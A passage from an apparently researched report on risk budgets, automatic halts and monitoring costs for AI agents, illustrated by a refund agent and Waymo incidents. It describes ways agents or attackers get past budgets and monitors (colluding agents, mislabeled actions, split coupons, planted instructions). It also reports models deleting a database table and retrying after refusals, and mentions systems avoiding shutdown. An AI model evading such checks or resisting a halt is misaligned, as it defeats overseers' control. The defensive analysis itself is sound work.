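Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tested an attack in which compromised agents split a $1.5 million transfer into small pieces. The separate checks let all of it through. The shared budget let through $459,000 however finely the attacker divided the money, because the charge depends on the amount at risk, not on the number of orders. Limiting each agent to 5% of the budget reduced that amount to $200,000, even with 40 agents working together.

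The shared budget also blocked useful work. It let through all ordinary purchases before the price alert, but only 14% of those during the burst. Once the agents had used up the budget, even ordinary purchases had to wait for the next refill. The simulation left out refunds to the budget, so it probably overstates how much useful work a shared budget would block.

### Why the limit on real losses is weaker

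Mohammadi and Bindschaedler distinguish two guarantees. The first, which the ledger enforces, is that the declared charges never exceed the budget. This requires reliable software, including a single consistent balance and a correct record of which agent made each request, but no knowledge of how large the losses will be. The second is that real losses stay within the limit, which also requires the charges to be right.

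When the software charged half the correct amount to the risk budget, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs, while the ledger still showed the company within budget. When it charged four times the correct amount, the agents could carry out only 5% of their proposed actions, measured by value. A company would soon notice that its agents had almost stopped buying, but it might not notice undercharging until the losses arrived. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler therefore recommend erring toward overcharging.

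Risk charges can also be wrong for only one kind of action. In another test, colluding agents labeled final transfers as refundable. They moved about $1 million, and losses exceeded the limit in 77% of runs. Having software outside the agents assign action types is meant to prevent this, so the security of the whole budget depends on that software. Accurate types are worth the effort because a budget that distinguished refundable from final payments allowed 1.8 times as much business as one that charged every payment its full value.

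Correlated losses are harder to deal with. The simulation's standard prices are set as if each order's recovery were independent of the others. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler then let the event that triggered a burst of buying also reduce the average recovery from 75% to 25%, as might happen if every buyer tried to cancel with the same supplier. Orders in the burst lost 75% of their value on average, but the software still charged 52%. Losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs.

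Raising the charges during the burst solved the problem only if the software detected the change almost immediately. With a delay of five steps, losses still exceeded the limit in 39% of runs, and with a delay of ten steps the correction was useless. A budget that depends on detecting the correlation is therefore subject to the monitor's detection delay.

Real agents seem to behave alike. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public test suites and found that the task largely determined which outside actions the agents took. When agents with different tasks came across the same planted instruction, an average of 84% of them took the same outside action. This supports the assumption that agents act together, but the records don't show whether their losses would be correlated.

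A percentile can also miss rare, severe losses. Suppose an action has a 4% chance of losing $10,000 and otherwise loses nothing. Its 95th-percentile loss is zero, so an agent could take it any number of times without using up the budget. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler note that the method doesn't require percentiles and mention expected shortfall as an alternative. At the 95% level, this is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, or $8,000 for this action. Expected shortfall seems the better choice for rare, severe losses.

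### Pricing each action as an insurer would

*Insuring Every Action*, which introduced the reserve described earlier, takes its pricing method from insurance. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) supplies the theory. The price of an action is the risk of carrying it out minus the risk of a safer default. For "pay this invoice", the default might be "draft the payment for approval". The contract fixes the default beforehand so that the company running the agent can't lower an action's price by comparing it with a risky alternative.

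The software can only estimate each action's risk, so it deducts an upper bound on that risk from the budget. Chen proves that if all the bounds hold at once with 95% probability, the total true risk of the agent's actions stays within the starting budget with at least 95% probability. This follows because the software never deducts more than remains, so the bounds can't add up to more than the starting budget. When the bounds hold, the true risks can't add up to more than that either.

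It is difficult to make all the bounds hold at once. *Insuring Every Action* divides the permitted 5% chance of failure equally among the actions. For 1,000 refunds, each bound may fail with a probability of only 0.005%, so the company has to estimate extremely rare losses. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's 95% charges are much easier to estimate, but about 50 in 1,000 actions would lose more than their charge. The total stays within budget only because other actions lose less than theirs, which is why correlated losses are such a serious problem.

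*Insuring Every Action* tested its method on five simulated customer-service cases, counting both wrong payments and wrongly refused customers as losses, because otherwise refusing everyone would look ideal. With no controls, the average loss was $302. A fixed cap on each action allowed 75% of the agent's activity, weighted by importance, and reduced the average loss only to $287. A budget of 700 units allowed 77% and reduced it to $147. This suggests pricing can be more selective than a cap, although five invented cases are little evidence about real customers.

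Another test showed how an agent could get around a badly designed budget. A $500 refund would have used 675 units, more than the 500 available, so the software blocked it. But coupons of up to $50 used no units, and the agent could issue ten of them. The revised rule counts 1.5 units for each dollar of the customer's running total above $50. Each $50 coupon after the first then uses 75 units, and ten use 675, the same as the single refund. But a budget of 500 would still cover seven coupons, worth $350, before the software blocked the eighth. The final version therefore calculates the total for the whole set before it releases any of them.

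Chen's theory rules out gains from splitting, but only within an "underwriting boundary," such as one customer's payments from one retailer over a set period. If the customer opens a second account, or the agent passes half the task to another agent, the total may start again from zero, so the retailer has to link the accounts itself.

A risk budget also doesn't prevent a single disastrous action if it is large enough to cover that action. In a trial with a real database, three language models each attempted two clean-up tasks. With a budget of 500 units, none of the 30 runs caused a loss. Deleting a whole table required about 6,359 units, and when the budget rose to 6,500, two of the models deleted the table in all five runs of one task. The third did so in two of five. A company that can't tolerate an action even once should forbid it or keep the budget below what the action requires.

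An agent may also keep trying after a refusal. At the lower budget, the models proposed between 1.0 and 2.4 more actions, on average, that would draw on the budget after their first refusal. Blocking over-budget actions limits the loss, but the agent stops only if another rule halts it.

### Budgets for an estimated level of risk

In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) use "risk budget" to mean a limit on the current level of risk, rather than a total that is used up. Their proposed system continually estimates the risk from an AI system's data, hardware and model, and intervenes when any of the three exceeds its own limit. An AI system that stayed just below its limits could therefore operate, and cause some expected harm, indefinitely.

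CENTRY observes only the AI system's inputs and actions, and infers the risks from them. Banerjee and Raju illustrate this with a medical assistant and invented numbers. The assistant is usually cautious when answering questions about combining medicines, and CENTRY assigns only a 4% probability to a confident answer without sources. When such an answer appears, its surprise is −ln 0.04 = 3.22, above the threshold of 2.5 for further investigation. CENTRY also infers a 97.7% probability that the data component is in a risky state, far above the permitted 30%. It therefore disables an unreliable source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give a confident answer. CENTRY predicts that this will reduce the probability to about 2%.

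This approach can respond to signs of trouble before anyone has recorded a loss, and it can repair one component while the rest of the system keeps running. However, inferring which component is at fault is error-prone because bad data and a bad model can produce the same answer. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that dividing total risk among three components is an accounting convention, and their list leaves out human oversight and outside tools.

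One of their theorems gives the probability that all three true risks stay within their limits for a set number of steps. To keep the total failure probability within 5% over 100 steps, with equal shares for each component and step, each component may have at most a 0.017% chance of exceeding its limit at each step. That 0.017% has to include any error in CENTRY's probability estimates. If those estimates could be too low by even 0.02 percentage points, the theorem would give no guarantee with equal shares. Banerjee and Raju haven't tested CENTRY on a real AI system, so nobody knows whether it could come close to this accuracy.

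### A lifetime allowance for mistaken updates

The retailer will also want to replace its agent with better versions. Each time, a test might by chance favour a version that is no better, and with enough updates this is likely to happen. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes an error-probability budget for systems that repeatedly modify themselves. A Gödel machine, an idea from 2003, changes its own program only after proving that the change is useful. The paper replaces the proof with a statistical test, and the budget limits the probability of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement.

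Their original method gives attempt k a share of 6δ/(π²k²), where δ is the lifetime allowance. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so the shares never total more than δ, however many attempts there are. The table shows the shares for an allowance of 5%. The last column shows the level that the evidence for a change, starting from 1, would have to reach in a betting test like those described earlier.

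| Attempt | Share of the allowance | Total used so far | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.04% | 3.04% | 33 |
| 2 | 0.76% | 3.80% | 132 |
| 3 | 0.34% | 4.14% | 296 |
| 10 | 0.03% | 4.71% | 3,290 |
| 100 | 0.0003% | 4.97% | 329,000 |

A failed attempt uses up its share of the budget just as a successful one does, so a developer who tests ten poor ideas leaves little for the eleventh. Unlike with a loss budget, the system can keep operating and testing new versions as this budget runs out, but it needs ever stronger evidence to adopt one. Wu and colleagues calculated that a test at the ordinary 5% level would accept one particular small improvement 29% of the time. At the level for a tenth attempt, under a slightly more generous schedule than the one in the table, this fell to 4.6%.

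In one experiment, a program adjusted the settings of a numerical method over 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. When it accepted any change that looked good in a quick check, it adopted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs. With a lifetime risk budget, it adopted none, and its final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but it needed about nine times as many evaluations. Testing every change at the 5% level, with no lifetime budget, also produced no mistakes and used slightly fewer evaluations.

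In a second set of simulations, the lifetime allowance reduced the share of runs with a mistaken update from 3–4% to about 0.2%. Nearly all the mistaken updates it prevented were changes with no effect, and the system ended up worse overall because it also rejected useful changes. The lifetime guarantee therefore seems worthwhile mainly where a single bad update could do serious harm. For the retailer, which can return to the previous version within minutes, an ordinary test for each update may be enough.

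Wu and colleagues also ran the method on an image classifier. The first proposed update raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points on 25,000 test draws, and the system adopted it. The second had looked slightly better during development but showed no gain in the final test, so the system kept the existing version. These two updates show that the procedure works in practice, but they are far too few to measure how often it makes mistakes.

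### Who sets, refills and audits the budget

The size of a budget is a business or political decision, and the company's tolerance for loss doesn't translate directly into a number of charges. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, doubling the budget let more orders through during the burst, but losses then exceeded the limit in 33% of runs, even though agents had lost only 48% of the limit on average with the original budget. Banerjee and Raju add that an organisation must first check whether the law permits the use, because no budget makes a prohibited use acceptable.

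How often the budget refills matters as much as its size. A daily limit restrains a burst, but a patient attacker can use a little less than the limit each day. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler spread an attack over three periods and refilled the budget each time, 72% of the attack succeeded. The retailer could add a monthly limit of 330 wrong payments to its daily limit of 16. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would reach the monthly limit in roughly 5% of months, and the agent that makes 15 wrong payments every day would reach it on day 22.

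A lifetime error allowance no longer limits lifetime error if it is refilled. If a company restarts a 5% allowance every year, it can guarantee only that the probability of a mistaken update over ten years is at most 50%. Wu and colleagues make the same point about restarting the risk budget without a new argument for its validity.

Companies will still need exceptions. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler would let an authorised person approve a limited number of further actions from a separate allowance, leaving the original budget unchanged. In the simulation, 50 such approvals per period restored 93% of the orders after the burst and added $75,000 of possible losses. The records would then show which losses someone chose to risk and which the budget failed to prevent. If the sales team could reset the balance itself, the budget would do little to limit losses.

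An auditor can check the charges against actual losses. If the charges are true 95th percentiles, about 5% of actions should lose more than their charge. If 15 of the last 100 settled orders did, the company is charging too little. The auditor has to wait for losses to settle, and the check reveals little about losses that occur once in several thousand actions. *Insuring Every Action* also proposes recording each charge, each decision and the balance before and after it in a log that nobody can edit. Its software always gives the same result for the same inputs, so an auditor could rerun a disputed decision.

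The auditor also has to check who can change the software that assigns types and prices. Wu and colleagues put the evaluator and the budget records outside the part of the system that may modify itself, since a system that could edit its own balance would have no effective limit. The limit also fails if a company runs several copies of the ledger and two of them can each approve the last $10,000, because the company can then overspend even though it records its spending.

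A budget also gives an attacker a new target. Someone who can't steal from the retailer could still submit enough bad claims to exhaust the day's budget by nine in the morning, leaving honest customers without refunds until the next day. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's separate budgets for each workflow reduce this problem. When one workflow misbehaved, separate budgets raised the share of work that a neighbouring workflow could complete from 48% to 89%. Customers still waiting when the agent stops need another way to have their claims handled, and whether stopping it does more good than harm depends on what happens to them.

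## When an automatic halt is safe

Halting the refund agent prevents further wrong payments, but it also delays refunds for every honest customer. The retailer has to weigh the wrong payments against the delays in advance, because nobody makes that judgment when an automatic halt triggers.

### The halting threshold

Let p be the probability that serious harm will occur if the agent carries on, H the cost of that harm and C the cost of stopping. Stopping costs C for certain, while continuing costs pH on average. Stopping is therefore cheaper when pH is greater than C, or

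p > C/H.

Suppose a day without the agent costs the retailer $5,000 in overtime and lost sales. Suppose also that on one day in 1,000, fraudsters find a story that fools the agent, which would wrongly pay out $50,000 if left running. The threshold probability of harm for halting is $5,000/$50,000, or 10%. The monitor raises an alarm on 90% of harmful days and 1% of the others.

Out of 100,000 days, 100 are harmful, and the monitor detects 90 of them. It also raises 999 false alarms on the other 99,900 days. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore 90/(90 + 999), or 8.3%, which is below the threshold. If the retailer stopped the agent at every alarm, it would pay $5,000 each time to prevent an average loss of $4,132.

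The margin is narrow. If false alarms occurred on 0.8% of ordinary days, the chance of harm after an alarm would be 10.1%, and halting would be right. Halting would also be right if one day in 800 were harmful. No retailer knows the frequency of such a rare event that precisely, so in a case this close the formula mostly shows that neither choice is a bad mistake. The formula is more useful when the costs of harm and halting are further apart. If the harm cost $1 million, the threshold would be 0.5%, and every alarm would justify a halt.

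H includes only the harm that stopping can still prevent. If $30,000 is already lost when the alarm goes off, only $20,000 is left to save, and the threshold rises to 25%. The formula also treats a loss of $50,000 as ten times as bad as a loss of $5,000. A small company that would go bankrupt if it lost $50,000 should stop at a lower probability than the formula gives.

The calculation takes for granted that the halt works and costs no more than expected. For that to be true:

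- the system must be able to reach a safe state, in which it can remain without causing further serious harm;
- detecting the problem and stopping must take less time than the harm takes to become irreversible;
- the stop must reach work that the system has queued or delegated;
- people must be able to bear the loss of service;
- the stopping mechanism must not depend on the system it stops;
- outsiders must not be able to trigger it cheaply;
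- restarting must have its own rule.

### Responses short of a full stop

Ignoring the alarm is also a poor choice, since it costs $4,132 on average. A milder response that costs c and prevents a share r of the harm has an expected total cost of c + (1 − r)pH. The costs and shares in the table are invented.

| Response to the alarm | Immediate cost | Harm prevented | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
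| Carry on | $0 | 0% | $4,132 |
| Full stop for the day | $5,000 | 100% | $5,000 |
| One-hour pause while staff check, then a full stop only if they find a problem | $600 | 100% | $1,013 |
| Reduced permissions (no refunds above $50) | $900 | 70% | $2,140 |
| Human approval of refunds above $50 | $1,000 | 80% | $1,826 |
| Handover to a simple program | $1,500 | 95% | $1,707 |

The pause is cheapest because the retailer pays $600 to check whether the problem is real, and then pays the $5,000 only in the 8.3% of cases where it is. This depends on staff being able to tell within an hour. If they miss one real problem in five, the expected cost of the pause rises to $1,757, slightly more than the simple program's.

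Operators can restrict a system's permissions more narrowly than by lowering its ceiling. In *The Alignment Flywheel*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) put a separate checker between an AI system and its actions. When a new kind of failure appears, the operators update the checker to block that kind of action, and the system keeps running unchanged. The retailer could block claims about one courier's lost parcels and let the agent keep refunding shoes. Malomgré and Simoens have shown in two demonstrations that the software runs, but they don't yet have evidence for all the uses they propose.

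Human approval works only if there are enough people to review the requests. If one employee can check 100 refunds a day, approving all 1,000 takes ten employees. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, ran into this problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the surge in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. The procedure had worked in smaller outages. An event that triggers one request for approval will often trigger hundreds, so an average day is a poor guide to how many staff the retailer needs.

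Handing control to simpler software avoids the wait. In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s for physical control systems, a complicated controller does the normal work and a simple one that engineers can verify takes over when necessary. The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still keep the machine safe. For example, a car at 70 miles per hour that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 82 metres to stop. If detecting the danger and switching controllers takes one second, the car travels another 31 metres before braking. If the software begins to react when an obstacle is 100 metres away, the car will hit it even if the braking program is flawless.

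At the retailer, the simple program might pay a refund only if the warehouse has scanned the returned item and the amount is at most $50, and pass every other request to staff. An auditor can check such a program line by line. But suppose it settles 400 of the 1,000 daily requests, and staff can decide only 200 of the other 600. The backlog then grows by 400 requests a day, which is two days' work for the staff, so a customer who applies a week after the switch waits 14 days. If the retailer has promised an answer within 14 days, its fallback is safe for about a week.

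### When a stopped car is dangerous

Halting a refund agent for an hour does little harm. Finding a safe state for a self-driving car is harder, because a stopped car may be in the way.

*Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a California Department of Motor Vehicles regulation, defines a "minimal risk condition" as a stable, stopped condition that a vehicle or its user may bring about to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The definition doesn't specify where the vehicle must stop, and it requires only an attempt to reduce risk, so a car stopped in the middle of a junction with its hazard lights on could arguably satisfy it.

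The rules for commercial services go further. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires permit applicants to describe how their cars can come to a controlled stop after a dangerous failure. The description must cover moving a safe distance from active traffic lanes where practicable, and systems that keep the car going until it reaches a place where it can stop. After some failures, then, the safest thing a car can do is keep driving for a while. Applicants for driverless permits must also report every time one of their test vehicles became immobilised in the previous 12 months, so the regulator counts a stop as a safety event in itself.

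Many of Waymo's cars stopped in bad places during the San Francisco power cut. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes videos of cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing. Some stopped in the middle of an intersection and forced other drivers to swerve, according to Associated Press' *Waymos Caused Chaos During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo then suspended the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. This second halt was much better than the first because the cars had somewhere to park.

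A stop that is safe for one car can be unsafe for a fleet. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could block emergency crews after an earthquake or during a fire. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them may require moving certain cars first, which is hard if remote staff handle each car separately.

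A safety restriction can leave a stopped car with no way out. In April 2024, a Waymo car without a passenger pulled over beside a freeway ramp, out of the traffic lane, in an area closed off by cones. Other cars followed it in, some with human drivers, and six Waymos ended up stuck. *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (The San Francisco Standard, 2024) reports that the first car's only other route led onto the freeway, where Waymo then required a human driver as a safety measure. Waymo's roadside team cleared the lanes within 30 minutes.

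A stop that is harmless at first may not stay harmless. On 4 July 2026, crowds and road closures after a fireworks display trapped about a dozen self-driving Waymo cars in San Francisco. According to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, some stood still for so long that their batteries ran out, and tow trucks had to remove them.

Passengers who lose a robotaxi service still have to travel. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, cites Waymo's figure that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If that figure applied to the cancelled trips, passengers who switched to ordinary taxis would be in more danger, and the decision to halt should take their injuries into account. However, the figure is an average over all kinds of driving, so it is weak evidence about the places where the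 cars perform worst.

### Stopping before the harm

In the freeway incidents of 2026, Waymo's cars should have stopped or slowed down but kept going. In May, a car carrying a San Francisco passenger, Elliot Slade, accelerated down a lane through a construction zone. In CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo*, Slade puts the speed at 70 miles per hour and says the car sped up for roughly 20 seconds. At 70 miles per hour, a car covers more than 600 metres in that time. Slade couldn't take the controls, and heard from a Waymo representative only after the car had left the freeway and pulled over.

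On 5 November, three Waymos entered a construction closure on US Route 101. Waymo said no one was injured and there were no collisions (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The next day, another Waymo tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway, and Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of it to make it slow down. On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company also suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

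Rides on city streets continued, so this was milder than a full stop. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* explains that the state's new rules also let the DMV limit a company's fleet size or the speeds and weather in which it operates. The DMV called the freeway service an "imminent hazard", which its rules define as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue until an investigation is complete. Like the halting threshold, this standard depends on both probability and severity, but it has no numerical cutoff and doesn't account for what is lost by stopping.

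A halt prevents harm only if detecting the problem, deciding to stop and stopping all happen before the harm becomes irreversible. Since July 2026, California has required robotaxi companies to certify that emergency officials can reach remote staff within 30 seconds, and that these staff can immobilise or move the car. That is fast enough for a car blocking a fire engine. But at 70 miles per hour a car covers more than 900 metres in 30 seconds, so software in the car has to stop it.

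The refund agent decides a request about every 86 seconds. If the monitor needs 20 minutes to raise an alarm and the halt takes another minute, the agent decides about 15 more requests before it stops. If the money leaves immediately, the halt can't recover any refunds paid in that time. If the bank holds each refund for 30 minutes, the retailer can still cancel them all, and adding this delay may be cheaper than building a faster monitor. The circuit breaker in Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation couldn't stop the buying in time when reports of losses arrived only after the burst was over.

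### What a halt leaves unfinished

Halting the agent doesn't undo the steps it has already taken. To pay a refund, the agent instructs the bank, marks the order as refunded and writes to the customer. If it is halted just after the first step, the money is on its way but the order still shows the refund as unpaid, so the agent may pay the customer again when it restarts. If it marks the order first and is halted before instructing the bank, the order shows a refund that was never sent.

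The usual remedy is to give each refund a unique reference number and save it before contacting the bank. If the agent sends the same number again after a restart, the bank rejects the second payment as a duplicate. Staff can also compare the bank's list with the order records before anyone restarts the agent. The halt can also block new payments at once but allow a few seconds for a payment in progress to finish.

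*Bounded Loops* proposes a design for running agents under fixed limits, with time reserved for this sort of tidying up. With a limit of 120 seconds and a reserve of 20, for example, the agent must stop work after 100 seconds and can use the last 20 to record how far it got. When a person uses the kill switch, the agent gets no time to wind down. This seems right for an emergency, but it makes a half-finished payment more likely, so the retailer still needs the reference numbers.

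Shutting down an agent also doesn't stop work it has already handed off, such as 40 refunds placed in the bank's evening batch and 30 claims passed to a second agent. The retailer can stop the second agent's payments too by having its payment server check for a halt at the time of each payment. To stop the 40 refunds, someone has to contact the bank before evening.

The halt must also survive a restart of the software. *Bounded Loops* limits how often a failed task can send earlier work back for repair, and it counts the repairs in a permanent log because a count held in memory would return to zero whenever the program crashed and restarted. When the developers removed this safeguard to see whether a test would detect the change, the program never finished running. If the retailer's halt is stored only in the agent's memory, the next crash will cancel it.

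### Keeping the switch out of reach

*Bounded Loops* treats a checker as independent of an agent if the two are separate objects, the checker ignores the agent's account of its own work, and the agent can't change the checker's code. If the agent alters a protected file, the software ends the run. An automatic halt needs the same independence from the AI system it stops, especially since a capable system may act to avoid being shut down.

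A halt switch and an agent that run on separate code can still fail at the same time. *Bounded Loops* does not claim that its agents and checkers err independently. According to Axios, the San Francisco power cut knocked out both traffic lights and mobile networks. The outage made Waymo's cars need remote help and also threatened the connection they needed to get it. California requires a redundant communications network for driverless cars, and a description of what the car can do if the link fails. The retailer should check whether its halt switch relies on the same cloud account or login service as the agent.

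If an operator can easily halt a system, other people may be able to halt it too. California's rules require companies to meet industry standards for defending against false vehicle commands. Such commands are a real danger because the rules also require a company to direct its whole fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an emergency official's message. This could save lives in a fire, but anyone who could forge the message could disrupt a city's traffic.

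If the refund monitor counts attempted frauds, pranksters can set it off with false claims, just as they can exhaust a risk budget. If pranks set off the alarm on another 2% of days, the chance that an alarm is real falls from 8.3% to 2.9%, and staff may ignore alarms, which helps serious fraudsters. The retailer can make this harder by counting only wrong refunds that the agent approved, and by blocking the accounts behind a burst of false claims before considering a halt.

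### When the monitor fails

Monitors can crash, lose their data or produce results too uncertain to use. A system "fails closed" if it blocks actions when its monitor fails in one of these ways, and "fails open" if it carries on.

Malomgré and Simoens favour blocking. Their software blocks an action if the checker's uncertainty about it is too high, or if auditors have examined too few cases of that kind. In their example, a patient reports a possible side effect, and a clinician asks an AI assistant to draft a reply about whether to keep taking the medicine. The hospital has reviewed little advice of this kind, so the software withholds the draft and sends the case for review. Blocking is reasonable here because the clinician can answer the patient without the assistant. It would be harder to defend if nobody but the assistant could answer until the next morning.

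A second argument for blocking is that an attacker who can disable the monitor would otherwise be free to do anything. But most monitor failures are probably ordinary faults that have nothing to do with fraud. When they are, the chance of a harmful day is still one in 1,000, so the expected harm from a day without the monitor is $50, while stopping the agent costs $5,000. Stopping the agent is worth the cost only if more than one monitor failure in ten coincides with a harmful day. This could well be true of failures that someone causes deliberately.

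The retailer can make different choices for different actions. While the monitor is down, the agent could keep issuing store credit, which the retailer can cancel, but hold back bank transfers. If there are signs of tampering, the agent should stop completely.

After the power cut, Waymo moved towards having its cars carry on rather than halt. It announced that it would give them information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". That should reduce the backlog of requests for confirmation from remote workers, but those confirmations were presumably meant to catch mistakes. Waymo didn't publish how often a confirmation had changed what a car did, so it is hard to judge how much protection the change removes.

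The software has to establish that the monitor has failed before choosing a response. *Bounded Loops* gives the example of a checker that finds a file it can't read. If the agent wrote the file, the work is bad and the agent should try again. If the file is the checker's own reference data, trying again is pointless and the run should stop. The files may be identical, so the software decides based on who was responsible for producing them, which the developer has to declare in advance. Before the developers adopted this rule, 24 of their checkers reported bad work as a checker failure, which ended runs that the agent could have fixed.

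The same question arises when the refund monitor looks up an order and finds nothing. The agent may have supplied a wrong order number, in which case the monitor should reject that one refund. Or the order database may be down, so the monitor can't check any refunds.

### Testing the halt by triggering it

All 69 task definitions in the software behind *Bounded Loops* included a time limit. The software validated the limit, displayed it before each run and recorded it afterwards. But it checked the elapsed time only between attempts, so the limit could not stop an attempt that had already begun. One task with a 120-second limit ran a single attempt for more than 300 seconds, until an unrelated default setting stopped it.

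When the developers fixed this, they found that many of the time limits themselves were too short. In 65 of the 69 tasks, the agent had 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, or six seconds each. The demonstration program used for testing took about 0.4 seconds per attempt, so it never came near the limit. Real agents took a median of 48 seconds per attempt, and up to 271. *Bounded Loops* concludes that every real run would have halted during its first attempt. This overstates the problem, since the median implies that more than half of first attempts would have finished, but hardly any agent could have made all ten attempts it was supposed to get.

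Another rule was meant to stop agents after several attempts that changed nothing. It never worked properly either, because the software compared the files with a snapshot from before the first attempt. One early change therefore made every later attempt look productive.

These limits all looked correct in the settings. *Bounded Loops* therefore proposes asking of every limit, "what test fails if I delete the enforcement?" If no test fails, nobody knows whether the limit works. With the repaired time check removed again, a run with a two-second limit lasted 60.1 seconds and the new test failed, as it should.

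A test can also pass because there was nothing for it to check. When the developers disabled all the tools available to their agents, three security tests still passed, since each checked that no tool had a certain flaw. Similarly, if a retailer triggers its halt on a quiet night and sees no payments afterwards, it can't tell whether the halt worked. It should first confirm that payments are going through, then trigger the halt and try to make another payment.

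A useful drill feeds the monitor fake bad refunds, of the kind Srivastava recommends, to test the whole chain from detection to the payment server. It should run while the queue is full, a second agent is at work and at least one payment is half complete. Staff should time the drill, compare the result with how long the bank holds a refund, and repeat the drill with the monitor disconnected. Waymo's experience suggests testing at the largest plausible scale, since its confirmation procedure had coped with small outages. California's rules require a company's safety case, its structured argument that the system is safe enough, to describe how the company tests its incident response plans, for example through simulations or dry runs.

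Drills can't establish that a halt is highly reliable. After 12 successful monthly drills, the retailer can claim with 95% confidence only that the halt fails less than 22% of the time, by the same formula used for clean test cases. But a single realistic drill would have exposed the missing time check, because that kind of fault occurs every time its conditions arise.

### Starting again

According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, Waymo had already paused its freeway rides in May 2026 after cars drove into construction sites, then recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed the rides in July. Potter adds that the recall report described more than a dozen entries into closed work zones. In November the cars were entering work zones again.

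Halting the service kept Waymo's cars out of freeway work zones while the halt lasted, but the evidence for restarting was too weak. The DMV now requires Waymo to show that it has corrected the fault before the restrictions end. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo must include evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

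Such evidence accumulates slowly in ordinary driving. If one freeway trip in 200 included a closed work zone, a company would need about 60,000 trips to collect 300 encounters, which is roughly how many it would need without an error to support a claim that the error rate is below 1%. It could collect them much sooner on a test track with cones, although the layouts would have to resemble real ones. Waymo is also continuing freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel, who can intervene if the car makes the same mistake.

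At the retailer, staff should settle any half-completed payments and then test the agent on the fraud story that caused the halt, including versions it hasn't seen. The agent can then restart with a low ceiling and a small share of the requests. A manager who isn't responsible for the day's sales should approve the restart, and the retailer should limit the number of restarts. If it resets Singh's mixture monitor after each alarm, for example, every restart permits up to another 133 excess errors over 1,000 refunds.

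## What runtime auditing costs

The retailer pays for its checks whether or not they find anything, so most of the cost of monitoring comes on days when nothing goes wrong. Monitoring has six kinds of cost.

| Cost | At the retailer | What it grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Software or a second model checks each refund | Actions checked, and the share that need a model |
| Waiting time | The customer waits while the check runs | Checks that must finish before the agent acts |
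| Labels and human review | Staff check a sample and clear refunds on hold | Cases sampled and alarms raised |
| Storage and privacy | The retailer keeps conversations and payment records | Requests, and how long it keeps the records |
| False alarms | The monitor delays an honest customer or stops a sound agent | Actions checked |
| Useful work refused | The agent leaves requests to staff | Strictness of the limit |

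A retailer that handles ten refunds a day spends about as much on writing the rules, calibrating the monitor and building the automatic halt as one that handles 10,000, so it pays more per refund.

### Rule checks and model judges

In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) translated the policies of a simulated airline and a simulated shop, including their refund rules, into a logic language that software can evaluate. They ran the same agents with and without the monitor. With 32 agents working at once, the monitor took a median of 0.19 milliseconds per decision, or 0.72 milliseconds measured from the agent's side. Retail tasks took 63.6 seconds on average with the monitor and 63.8 without it, so any delay was too small to see. Airline tasks rose from 67.1 to 70.7 seconds. Model fees rose from 25.6 to 26.1 cents per retail task, which would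 add about $5 per 1,000 refunds.

The check takes less than a millisecond, so it can't by itself add 3.6 seconds to a task. Some of the extra time comes after a refusal, when the agent reads the reason and tries something else. In another of Palumbo and colleagues' tests, agents had to get approval before consulting a drug database. They often tried to consult it without approval, and the average run grew from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds while the cost rose by about a fifth.

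How much runtime auditing slows a system depends on the workload as well as the rules. *ActPlane* (2026) enforces rules inside the operating system. With 32 rules, it added 1.9% to the running time of a replayed series of agent tool calls and 6.5% to compiling the Linux kernel, compared with running each without rules. The agent spends most of its time waiting for its model, while compiling constantly creates files and processes, each of which triggers a check. *AgentWall* (2026) made decisions quickly, averaging 0.198 milliseconds on a handful of test commands, but it blocked one command that it should have referred to the user.

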